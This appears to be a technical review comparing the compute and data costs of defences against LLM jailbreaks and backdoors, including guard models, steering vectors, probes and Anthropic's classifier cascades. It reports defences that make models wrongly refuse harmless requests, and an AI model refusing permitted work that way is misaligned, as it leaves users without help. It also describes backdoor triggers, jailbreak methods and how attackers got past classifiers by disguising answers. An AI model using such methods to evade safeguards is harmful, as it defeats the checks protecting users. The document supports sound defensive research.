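# Comparing Test-Time and Fine-Tuning Defences for Language Models by Compute, Samples and Model Calls

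## Two kinds of defence and where their costs fall

Researchers have built two broad kinds of defence against attacks that make a large language model produce harmful or sabotaged output. A test-time defence acts while the model is answering and leaves its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged. A fine-tuning defence changes the weights through further training before deployment. Both aim to lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the defence is meant to prevent, but they use different resources at different times.

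Suppose a paper compares a test-time defence that places eight worked examples before every user's question with a fine-tuning defence that trains the model on 500 examples. The test-time defence needs only "a single pass" to answer, but the model must process the eight examples with every question, perhaps a million times a day. The developer fine-tunes the model once, after which it needs no more compute per question than before. Which defence uses less compute overall depends on the length of the examples and the number of questions. The paper's ranking by attack success rate accounts for neither, so even if the test-time defence comes out slightly ahead, readers can't conclude that it is more efficient because it uses eight examples instead of 500.

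Published comparisons run into the same difficulty. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compares ReAgent, a test-time defence for models that act through tools, with fine-tuning on up to 3,000 samples. Fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 90 per cent, and the paper concludes that ReAgent is better on both efficacy and cost-effectiveness. Those figures establish that ReAgent is more effective, at least against the attacks tested, but judging cost-effectiveness also requires a common unit for the training samples and the extra work ReAgent does at every answer.

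### Jailbreaks and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it would normally refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, defines it as a transformation of a harmful prompt. The attacker rewrites the prompt, for example as role-play, a coding task or a long conversation that gradually becomes harmful, and succeeds if the answer fulfils the intent of the original. The attacker often needs only the public chat interface.

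An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, by adding doctored examples to the training data. The resulting model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a known case in which a model that classifies the mood of a text labels a negative sentence positive whenever it contains the meaningless word "cf". Hubinger and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), planted backdoors that survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models. A developer therefore cannot count on the safety training it already runs to remove a backdoor.

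### Defences that act while the model answers

The simplest test-time defence is to add text to the prompt. A developer can add a safety reminder to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or add demonstrations, which are worked examples that steer the model's answer. Mo and colleagues tried demonstrations against backdoors, partly because of the cost of retraining and partly because many companies build on a model they can reach only as a web service and so cannot retrain. For each query they drew one to five clean examples per answer category and placed them in the prompt of a poisoned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, with rare words as triggers, five random examples per category cut the attack success rate from 99.12 to 17.28 per cent, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 96.60 to 95.77 per cent. Adding a written explanation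 to each example brought the attack success rate down to 10.31 per cent. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) uses demonstrations against jailbreaks.

Repeated sampling runs the model more than once per prompt. SmoothLLM, for instance, runs it on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority result, because the alterations are expected to break a fragile attack string.

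Checking models are separate models that read the prompt, the answer or both, and block what they judge harmful. Llama Guard is a widely used example. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such guardrails, measures the delay and graphics-card memory they add, and notes that a check in front of the main model saves computation on the prompts it blocks. Some filters need almost no computation per prompt. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) flags unnatural text by looking up how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in ordinary writing, though the lookup table was built from a trillion tokens of text.

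Steering vectors work inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, set out the common recipe: average the activations over responses that show the behaviour in question (μ⁺), average them over responses that do not (μ⁻), and take the difference,

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

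Adding or subtracting δ during generation then pushes the model towards or away from the behaviour. The addition takes only a few thousand operations per layer, but some test-time backdoor defences also run a clean reference model alongside the suspect one, which adds a non-trivial amount of computation. A developer can also use such a direction to make a weight edit, a one-off calculated change to the weights, which moves the computation to before deployment.

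### Defences that retrain the model

In supervised safety training, the developer collects prompts and the responses the model should give, then adjusts the weights until the model gives them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a small number of carefully designed safety examples made open models much safer, but that too many made them treat safe requests as dangerous.

The same technique can be used against backdoors by training on clean prompts and responses in the hope that the model forgets the trigger, but results have been uneven. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with six different backdoors. Plain fine-tuning lowered the mean attack success rate from 99.50 to 69.25 per cent. When they inserted the known trigger into the same training prompts, so that the model learnt to ignore it, the mean fell to 29.42 per cent. The standard deviation was about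 41 points for both methods, each of which worked well on some backdoors and hardly at all on others.

Adversarial training adds a search for inputs, or disturbances of the activations, that make the model misbehave. The developer then trains the model to respond properly under them. BEEAR, a backdoor defence that Kim and colleagues describe, does this with disturbances of the model's internal representation of the text. Because the search also takes computation, the method needs more computation than the number of training examples suggests.

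### Counting the work

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of input through the network. The model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one pass, but it generates its answer one token at a time, with a new pass for each, because every token depends on those before it. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 forward passes. In the example above, "single pass" means that the model generates one answer.

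If many prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them. This caching greatly reduces the computation needed for a fixed safety instruction or set of demonstrations. It helps little when the examples change with every query, as they do in the experiments of Mo and colleagues.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Boreiko and colleagues use total FLOPs to measure the budget of an attacker because the count does not depend on the hardware, and the same reasoning applies to a defender. Two rules of thumb give the count for a model with N parameters (weights):

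- running the model costs about 2N FLOPs per token;
- training it costs about 6N FLOPs per token.

The first rule holds because, for each token, nearly every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per weight. Training runs the same forward pass, then a backward pass with two calculations of about 2N operations each. One carries the error signal back through the layers, and the other works out how each weight should change. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet* gives the same split of 2N forward and 4N backward, for a total of 6N.

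Many fine-tuning defences use less compute than 6N because they rely on low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, made of two narrow matrices whose product has the shape of the original. *Fine-tuning*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson, gives an example in which two rank-two matrices with 4,000 numbers in total replace a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with a million, a 250-fold reduction. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that such adapters have enough capacity for datasets of typical post-training size, and a few hundred safety examples are well within that range.

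The saving in computation is far smaller than 250-fold. The model still runs forwards in full, and the error signal still has to travel back through every frozen layer. Only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights drops out, which leaves about 4N per token, two thirds of the 6N needed for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the laboratory's results, gives a matching measured figure of about 67 per cent. The percentage of parameters trained, such as 0.4 per cent, is therefore informative about memory and storage but very little about compute.

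### A running example

Take a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 300. Running the model costs 2 × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, so one undefended response costs

800 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 1.28 × 10¹³ FLOPs.

Reading the prompt accounts for 8 × 10¹² of that total and writing the answer for 4.8 × 10¹². Training takes more compute per token. If a training example also has 800 tokens, one pass over it takes as much compute as three undefended responses with full fine-tuning, or two with low-rank fine-tuning. Developers usually make several passes over their examples, and the compute grows in proportion.

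These rules leave out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the earlier ones. Attention takes roughly 4 × layers × width FLOPs per token for every earlier token in view, so its compute per token grows with the length of the text. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a common shape at this size, that adds less than 3 per cent even to the compute for the last of the 800 tokens. By about 30,000 tokens of context, attention takes as much compute as everything the 2N rule counts. The rule is therefore reliable for a defence that adds a few hundred tokens to a short prompt, but not for one that fills the prompt with hundreds of demonstrations.

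FLOPs are also a poor guide to waiting time. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives 150 trillion operations per second for its GPT-NeoX training library on one A100 graphics card. At that rate the example response would take less than a tenth of a second. In practice it takes much longer, because at two bytes per weight the card has to fetch 16 gigabytes of weights from memory for each new token and does little arithmetic with them. Providers spread the fetching over more tokens by answering many users at once, but each user still waits for 300 steps in a row. Extra tokens that the model only reads add far less waiting time than tokens it has to write, even though the FLOP count is about the same.

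### Three labels for cost

The division between training and answering is standard in the literature. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sorts jailbreak defences into those for the training phases and those for the inference phases, and Kim and colleagues divide backdoor defences in much the same way. In their survey of May 2026, Xu and colleagues also label each of 20 jailbreak defences by the work it requires. Seven are labelled "training", which means that the work is done when the developer fine-tunes the target model. The other 13 require work at answer time. Three of these are "iterative" and take several rounds of inference for one suspect prompt, while ten are "single-pass" and take one round.

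This is a useful first classification, and most surveys do not attempt one. But the same survey measured the overhead of five defences, four of which are single-pass.

| Defence | What it does | Label | Extra tokens | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitBreaker | fine-tunes the model | training | 0 | 0.21 |
| SelfReminder | adds a safety reminder | single-pass | 87 | 1.36 |
| Hidden State Guard | checks internal activations | single-pass | 298 | 3.23 |
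| LlamaGuard | checks with a second model | single-pass | 636 | 0.82 |
| Aligner | rewrites the answer | single-pass | 2,279 | 29.68 |

Like "one call", "one round" can cover any number of tokens. Among the defences with that label, the extra tokens vary by a factor of 26 and the delay by a factor of 36. In the running example, SelfReminder's 87 tokens would add about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs, or 11 per cent of the base compute. Aligner's tokens would add about 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or two and a half times the base compute, if they all pass through its 7-billion-parameter model. The delay doesn't always rise with the number of tokens. LlamaGuard handles twice as many extra tokens as Hidden State Guard in a quarter of the time, but it uses about 15 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 6 for Hidden State Guard.

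The labels also record only one stage at which a defence uses resources, and many defences use them at two. Most of the ten single-pass defences needed fine-tuning at some point, often of a helper model rather than the target. The label is the same whether a company downloads LlamaGuard, which is already trained, or does all the training for its own checker.

"Training" is just as broad. It covers both Constitutional AI, an alignment method for a whole assistant, and the small safety dataset of *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Xu and colleagues point out that the number of models matters too, because each needs its own fine-tuning, whereas one checking model can be used for several.

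Some defences combine fine-tuning with test-time checks. *MetaDefense* (2025) fine-tunes the model on two sets of instruction data. At test time, it adds a defence prompt to each query before generation starts and checks again during generation. It therefore needs extra compute both in training and for every response, and classifying it as only one kind of defence would leave out part of that compute.

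## What a defence adds to the cost of each response

Papers on test-time defences often measure the computation a defence uses by the number of LLM calls. A call is one request to a language model. Calls are easy to count, but the count leaves out the model's size and the number of tokens it reads and writes, which together determine nearly all of the computation.

### Five defences in calls and in FLOPs

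In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter model reads 500 tokens and writes 300, which takes 1.28 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The developer adds one defence at a time.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds the most compute of the five defences. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and the model answers every copy. A simple test, such as a search for refusal phrases, then sorts the answers into jailbroken and not jailbroken, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers from the larger group. With ten copies, the model writes ten answers instead of one, so the defence adds nine responses, or 9 × 1.28 × 10¹³ = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

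Eight demonstrations of 100 tokens each add 800 input tokens but no extra model calls. Processing these tokens takes 800 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 1.28 × 10¹³ FLOPs, as much as the undefended response. If the demonstrations never change, caching removes most of this compute. Later tokens must still attend to the cached ones, which takes about 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per response, less than 3 per cent of the undefended response's compute.

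The developer could instead ask the same model, in a second call, whether its finished answer is harmful. The model then reads the 800 tokens of the exchange again and writes a verdict of about five tokens, which takes 1.29 × 10¹³ FLOPs plus a little for the wording of the question. Caching can help here too, because the model has just processed those 800 tokens, but only if the question comes after them in the same conversation. Pasting the exchange into a new template changes the start of the text, so the model has to process all of it again.

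A separate checker with 1 billion parameters that reads only the prompt also takes one call, but uses 500 × 2 × 10⁹ = 10¹² FLOPs. A steering vector at one layer of width 4,096 needs 4,096 additions per token, or about 3 × 10⁶ FLOPs over the 800 tokens.

| Defence | Extra calls | Extra FLOPs | Share of the undefended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten perturbed copies | 9 | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 900% |
| Same model checks its answer | 1 | 1.29 × 10¹³ | 101% |
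| Eight demonstrations, uncached | 0 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 100% |
| 1-billion-parameter prompt checker | 1 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 8% |
| Steering vector at one layer | 0 | 3.3 × 10⁶ | under 0.0001% |

The self-check and the small checker each add one model call, but the self-check uses about thirteen times as much computation. The demonstrations add no calls, yet they use as much computation as the self-check and about four million times as much as the steering vector, which also adds no calls. Ranking the defences by calls would put the demonstrations ahead of the small checker, although they use nearly thirteen times as much computation.

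### Two meanings of "a single forward pass"

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, "single-pass" means one round of inference, which can include hundreds of forward passes. Other papers use the phrase literally. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a detector of harmful text that needs "just a single forward pass". A language model processes the text once, and a small classifier computes a verdict from the most informative activations across all the layers. Guard models such as LlamaGuard instead generate their verdict as text, one token at a time.

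Skipping the written verdict mainly saves time. It saves little computation, because a 4-billion-parameter guard uses 6.4 × 10¹² FLOPs to read the 800-token exchange, and a five-token verdict adds less than 1 per cent to that.

The saving in computation is large only when the guarded model makes the single pass anyway. The activations then already exist, and the classifier is the only added computation. On a 4-billion-parameter model, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters, so a verdict takes roughly 3 × 10⁷ FLOPs. If the developer runs SIREN on a separate 4-billion-parameter model, that model's forward pass adds 6.4 × 10¹² FLOPs. "A single forward pass" describes both arrangements correctly, but the second takes some 200,000 times as much computation as the first.

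The cheapest classifiers of this kind are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the cost of a probe that uses all L layers of a model of width d as

2Ld FLOPs per token,

because each of the d numbers at each layer takes one multiplication and one addition. With 46 layers and a width of 4,096 that makes about 377,000 FLOPs, against 8 billion for running a 4-billion-parameter checker on the same token. For the model in the running example, with 32 layers, the probe would add 2.1 × 10⁸ FLOPs to the whole response, or less than 0.002 per cent. Using fewer layers would be a false economy. Cunningham and colleagues found that the attack success rate was lowest, at about 1.4 per cent, with all of them.

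### Waiting time and memory

Ten calls in a row take about ten times as long as one. If the calls don't depend on each other, the provider can run them as a batch, and the user waits only a little longer than the slowest call takes. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) timed two defences both ways on an A100 graphics card, with prompts from the jailbreak benchmark JailbreakBench. SmoothLLM with ten copies added 2,000 milliseconds when the copies ran in sequence and 500 when they ran in a batch. For Erase-and-check, which deletes parts of the prompt and checks 20 of the resulting versions, batching cut the delay from 4,200 to 880 milliseconds.

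Batching shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. SmoothLLM still needed about 4,260 extra tokens per question and Erase-and-check about 9,000, and a card processing ten copies of one question has less capacity for other users. SmoothLLM also made the answers worse because the model received damaged prompts. GPT-4's mean score on four benchmarks fell from 69.7 to 58.0.

Li and colleagues' own defence adds 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens for the guarded model to read. A small encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't write it, picks out the words that carry the request, and the developer adds them to the system prompt. The token count excludes the encoder's own reading of the full prompt, which takes little compute because the encoder is small. Token counts, like call counts, are comparable only between models of the same size.

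Some calls must run one after another because each needs the result of the one before. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sends every finished answer through a chain of LLM agents. In the three-agent version, the first agent works out the intention behind the answer, the second guesses what prompt could have produced it, and the third gives the verdict. With LLaMA-2-13B as the agents' model on one H100 card, the check took 2.81 seconds with a single agent doing all the steps, 5.53 seconds with two agents and 6.95 seconds with three.

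Zeng and colleagues say that the time depends mainly on the total number of tokens written. The single agent was faster because it tended to skip reasoning steps. Going from one agent to three lowered the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 from 9.44 to 7.95 per cent and wrongful refusals from 9.24 to 6.76 per cent, but made the delay two and a half times as long. The exact times are specific to the hardware and models of 2024, but any defence in which agents wait for one another's text will also add delay.

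A second model also takes up memory. The model in the running example needs 16 gigabytes. A 1-billion-parameter checker adds 2 gigabytes and a 7-billion-parameter checker adds 14, close to the 15 that Xu and colleagues measured for LlamaGuard. Neither a model that checks its own answers nor parallel copies require a second set of weights, but each parallel copy needs its own store of intermediate results. That store can reach half a megabyte per token for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, or about 4 gigabytes for ten copies of the running example, although many newer models store less. A checker's weights occupy memory even when the service is idle, so the memory used per response is highest for a service with little traffic.

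### Tokens read and tokens written

A study from July 2026 makes it possible to check how much more time written tokens take than read ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven jailbreak defences on six open models. Their discussion of cost concentrates on three of the models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and an appendix gives measurements for all six. The questions came from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary user requests. These are some of the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

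| Defence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Latency (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.48 | 3,005 |
| ICD (demonstrations) | 120 | 408 | 10.16 | 2,476 |
| PriorityGoal (long safety prompt) | 811 | 493 | 12.35 | 3,092 |
| LlamaGuard | 789 | 502 | 12.41 | 2,988 |
| Intention Analysis (works out the user's aim first) | 579 | 634 | 16.44 | 3,868 |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.18 | 17,883 |

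Latency per written token is about 25 milliseconds in every row. The original table gives no unit for latency, but seconds fit, because the A6000 card used in the study takes about 21 milliseconds to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory, which it does for each token written. PriorityGoal makes the model read twelve times as many tokens and more than doubles the FLOPs, but latency and energy barely change.

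That would not hold on every server. The timings look like those of a GPU answering one question at a time, with most of its arithmetic capacity idle. On a busy server that batches many users' questions, processing 750 extra tokens takes capacity away from the other questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that the absolute figures depend on batch size, caching and other details of the set-up.

They report that SmoothLLM increases both latency and energy on this model by more than 400 per cent, but their measurements show an increase of about 500 per cent, to about six times the level without the defence. The number of tokens read and written also rises sixfold on all six models, which corresponds to about six responses per question rather than the ten in the calculation above. The number of copies is a setting, so two papers that report SmoothLLM's overhead may have used different values.

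SafeDecoding, a defence from 2024 that runs a safety-tuned copy of the model beside the original for the first few tokens of each answer, came with its own measure of delay:

time ratio = average time per generated token with the defence ÷ average time per generated token without it.

A ratio of 1.05 means that each token takes 5 per cent longer. Dividing by length allows answers of different lengths to be compared. The ratio works well for a defence that slows token generation, but less well for one that adds a fixed delay at the start. At 25 milliseconds per token, a prompt check that takes one second gives a ratio of 1.13 on a 300-token answer and 3 on a 20-token refusal.

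The result also depends on which tokens are included in the average. For SmoothLLM on Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is 1.01 when all 3,016 generated tokens are counted and about 6 when only those in the answer the user receives are counted. The second figure reflects how long the user waits.

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still generating it. The 300-token answer takes 7.5 seconds to complete, but the user can start reading almost at once. A check that needs the finished answer delays the first word by those 7.5 seconds plus its own running time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for Anthropic's Claude models that avoids this delay. Its answer classifier scores the text so far at every new token and stops the answer as soon as the score is too high. The user may already have seen something harmful by then, which happened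 in 1.17 per cent of cases in a test with 10,000 jailbreak outputs.

### Measuring cost on harmless traffic

Nearly all requests to a deployed model are harmless, so their cost determines what a provider pays. Researchers often time a defence on attack prompts instead, because they already have those prompts. The AutoDefense times come from 33 harmful prompts, and the SmoothLLM and Erase-and-check delays come from a jailbreak benchmark.

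Refusals are short, so a defence adds less computation when the model refuses. If the model in the running example refuses in 20 tokens, the response takes 8.3 × 10¹² FLOPs instead of 1.28 × 10¹³, and the writing time falls by 93 per cent. A self-check then reads 520 tokens instead of 800, and SmoothLLM's nine extra copies take 7.5 × 10¹³ FLOPs instead of 1.15 × 10¹⁴. A benchmark made up entirely of refused attacks would therefore understate the computation of both defences by about a third, and the delay from SmoothLLM by much more.

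Testing on harmless prompts does not by itself give a reliable measure of the tokens and time a defence adds, because the defended model may refuse those prompts too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, retokenization, which breaks the words of the prompt into unusual pieces, cut Phi-3.5-mini's mean answer from 568 tokens to 289 and its latency from 19.47 to 10.06 seconds. But the defended model also fully refused 40.2 per cent of the harmless Open Assistant questions, compared with 2.8 per cent without the defence. Much of the apparent saving therefore probably came from leaving questions unanswered.

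A shorter answer can also be a real saving. With demonstrations in its prompt, Mistral-7B wrote 306 tokens on average instead of 436 and finished in 8.63 seconds instead of 12.25. Full refusals rose only from 2.0 to 3.5 per cent, far too little to explain the difference. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell by about one percentage point. Readers need the refusal rates to distinguish this result from the one for Retokenization.

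The same study tested a perplexity filter, which flags unnatural-looking prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based filters of this kind for general-purpose assistants because of their low overhead. The filter led to full refusals of 43 to 45 per cent of the harmless Open Assistant questions, depending on the model, yet the mean output rose by 8 to 10 per cent. If the filter had blocked these prompts before the model wrote anything, the mean should have fallen by nearly half. Either the averages leave out the blocked prompts or the model wrote answers that nobody would have seen, and the filter's true overhead per useful answer differs between the two cases. Averaging over the questions that the model answers both with and without the defence is one way to avoid this problem.

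Fine-tuning defences add no tokens by design, but safety training can change the length of answers, for instance by teaching the model to add warnings or explain its refusals. If the mean answer in the running example grows from 300 to 330 tokens, each response needs another 4.8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs and takes 10 per cent longer to generate. That is about half the computation of the 1-billion-parameter checker, though most papers would count the defence as adding none per response. Fine-tuning can also shorten the mean answer. If the model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests in 20 tokens each, the mean falls by 14 tokens and the defence appears to save computation. Any calculation of break-even volume has to include these differences.

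Low-rank adapters add little compute to each response, and none if the developer merges them into the original weights. If the developer keeps an adapter separate, for example to switch it on for only some customers, compute per response rises by roughly the adapter's share of the parameters, such as 0.4 per cent.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and an expensive one only on the exchanges that the cheap check flags. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and the first sends on a share p of the traffic, the expected cost per response is

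C = c₁ + p × c₂.

This takes less compute than running the second check on everything as long as p is below 1 − c₁/c₂. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter checker in the running example flags 10 per cent of prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter model then checks its own answers to those. The expected extra compute is 10¹² + 0.1 × 1.29 × 10¹³ = 2.3 × 10¹² FLOPs, or 18 per cent of the compute for the undefended response. Running the self-check on every answer would add 101 per cent. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because each one triggers the second check rather than a refusal.

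Anthropic has published overhead figures for several versions of such a system. The original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 were two separate models rather than a cascade. One checked every prompt and the other checked every answer. Both were fine-tuned on synthetic conversations that followed a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to under 5 per cent. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers added an inference overhead of 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

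The 23.7 per cent is a ratio of prices, not of FLOPs. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, which averaged 19,323 tokens read and 607 written, and applied the company's per-token customer prices. The guarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the classifiers were versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the time, Sonnet's list prices were 3 dollars per million tokens read and 15 per million written, and Haiku's were 0.80 and 4. At those prices, an average exchange cost 6.7 cents and the two classifiers added 1.6 cents, which is almost exactly the reported 23.7 per cent.

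The percentage depends on the traffic's mix of read and written tokens, because written tokens cost five times as much as read ones and the classifiers write almost nothing. For the running example, with 500 tokens read and 300 written, the overhead at the same prices is about 11 per cent. If Anthropic had prompted Sonnet itself to check its real traffic, the overhead would have been about 89 per cent.

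Attackers later got past these classifiers by having the model disguise its answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that an answer seemed harmless when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which classifies the answer together with the question and repeats the check as the answer grows. This is practical only with caching. Without it, checking the running example's answer every 50 tokens would mean rereading the whole exchange each time, for a total of 4,050 tokens instead of 800. Even with caching, the exchange classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the earlier pair.

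The next version was a cascade. Its first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic to it. In units of c₂, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, with 77 per cent of the total going to the first stage, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3 in that reduction, and everything else, including the cascade, accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

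The first stage now accounted for most of the defence's compute, so the final version replaced it with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5 per cent of traffic, so C is about 0.055 × c₂. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives just under 8, in line with the reported eightfold reduction.

| System | Compute overhead (earlier pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on production traffic |
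|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system that uses the least compute per response also has the lowest vulnerability rate. However, the rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities respectively, in 198,000 to 695,000 queries per system. These counts support the conclusion that the last three systems were at least as robust as the first, but they are too small to rank those three.

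The 3.5 in the second column is a percentage of the earlier classifiers' overhead, not the overhead on each response. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a company post about the same system, puts the overhead relative to the guarded model at roughly 1 per cent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". That is plausible, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent is 0.8 per cent, although the classifiers behind the two figures were not identical. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model, because Opus was large and expensive.

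The expected compute is an average, and the amount added varies between exchanges. Most users notice nothing, but each exchange that the probe escalates also needs the full compute of the second check. If escalated exchanges are longer than average, p should be the share of tokens rather than of exchanges. The value of p also depends on the traffic. The probe escalates nearly everything on a benchmark of jailbreaks, so the final system would appear to use about 18 times as much compute there as it does in production. Refusals cause the opposite error, making the compute appear too low. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a company that serves chemists should expect a higher p than the 5.5 per cent measured on general traffic, and therefore a higher bill.

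## What counts as a sample

"Example" can refer to several kinds of data, and papers usually count only one or two of them. The few examples that test-time defences seem to need may therefore not include all the data they use.

| Kind of sample | What the developer uses it for | When a model processes it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | steering the answer from inside the prompt | with every response |
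| Contrast pair | calculating a steering vector | once, before deployment |
| Calibration sample | setting a threshold, layer or strength | at least once, before deployment |
| Selection example | choosing between candidate prompts or demonstrations | once for each candidate |
| Fine-tuning pair | changing the weights | in every training pass |
| Machine-generated variant | adding to any of the kinds above | once when a model writes it, then as above |
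| Data behind a borrowed model | nothing directly, because someone else trained on it | before the project began |

A paper can accurately report that its steering vector needs "fewer than ten" contrast pairs even when the full defence takes more than 200 prompts to build. Suppose the vector is built from eight pairs, each made up of a harmful prompt and a harmless one, for a total of 16 prompts. The developer then chooses which of the model's 32 layers to steer, and how strongly, by testing the options on another 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which brings the total to 216. If a downloaded checker decides when to steer, the thousands of labelled prompts used to build the checker add to that total.

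### Calibration data

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2025) trains no weights but still needs a fair amount of data. It uses two directions in the model's activations. The toxic direction separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and the jailbreak direction separates jailbreaks from plainly worded harmful prompts. To find the toxic direction, the developer pairs harmful and benign prompts at random, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's in each pair, and keeps the direction that accounts for most of the differences. The same steps with jailbreaks and plainly worded harmful prompts give the jailbreak direction. If a new prompt matches both directions closely enough, JBShield strengthens the toxic direction and weakens the jailbreak direction while the model answers.

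The contrast pairs also serve as calibration samples. They determine which layer to use (the one where the two groups' activations differ most), how close a match has to be, and how far to shift the activations.

According to the paper's text, JBShield needs only about 30 jailbreak prompts for each type of attack. The paper's table of defences lists about 90 prompts because it also counts 30 harmful and 30 benign ones. Covering all nine attacks in the experiments would take 30 + 30 + 9 × 30 = 330 prompts, even if every attack shared the same harmful and benign ones.

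The table also lists the extra data that other defences need:

| Defence | How it works | Extra prompts | Fine-tunes the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | puts refusals in the prompt | about 1 | no |
| GradSafe | compares gradient patterns | about 4 | no |
| SafeDecoding | favours safe tokens | about 70 | yes |
| JBShield | detects and shifts two directions | about 90 | no |
| Gradient Cuff | measures how sensitive refusal is to small changes | about 100 | no |
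| DRO | trains a prefix for the prompt | about 200 | no |
| Perplexity filter | flags unnatural text | about 500 | no |
| LED | retrains the layers that matter most for safety | about 700 | yes |
| Llama Guard | checks with a separate model | 13,997 | no |

SafeDecoding fine-tunes an adapter for the target model, yet it uses fewer prompts than five of the seven defences that don't change the target's weights. The number of samples therefore doesn't distinguish test-time defences from fine-tuning defences. Some entries also depend on how the defence is configured. The table lists ICD with one demonstration, but other researchers have run it with ten.

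Prompts also differ in how hard they are to obtain. JBShield's benign prompts come from Alpaca, a public dataset. Jailbreak prompts take more work, because most attacks query the target model repeatedly until a prompt succeeds. According to Zhang and colleagues, PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to fool another, takes about 20 queries, and GCG, which searches for an effective string of characters, takes about 2,000. If each prompt takes that many, 30 PAIR prompts take 600 queries and 30 GCG prompts take 60,000.

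### One observed attack and a thousand variants

A developer with only one example of a new attack can ask a language model to write more. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this idea. The researchers had seen new jailbreak defences broken within hours of release, and proposed that providers watch for new attacks and adapt quickly instead of trying to stop every attack in advance.

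The researchers tested the defence on six attack strategies, including PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking and requests written in ciphers such as the Caesar cipher. For each strategy, the defender sees one or a few successful attacks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads one of these attacks, summarises how it works and writes a similar prompt for a different harmful request. The researchers generated 1,000 of these variants per strategy and combined them with harmless user queries.

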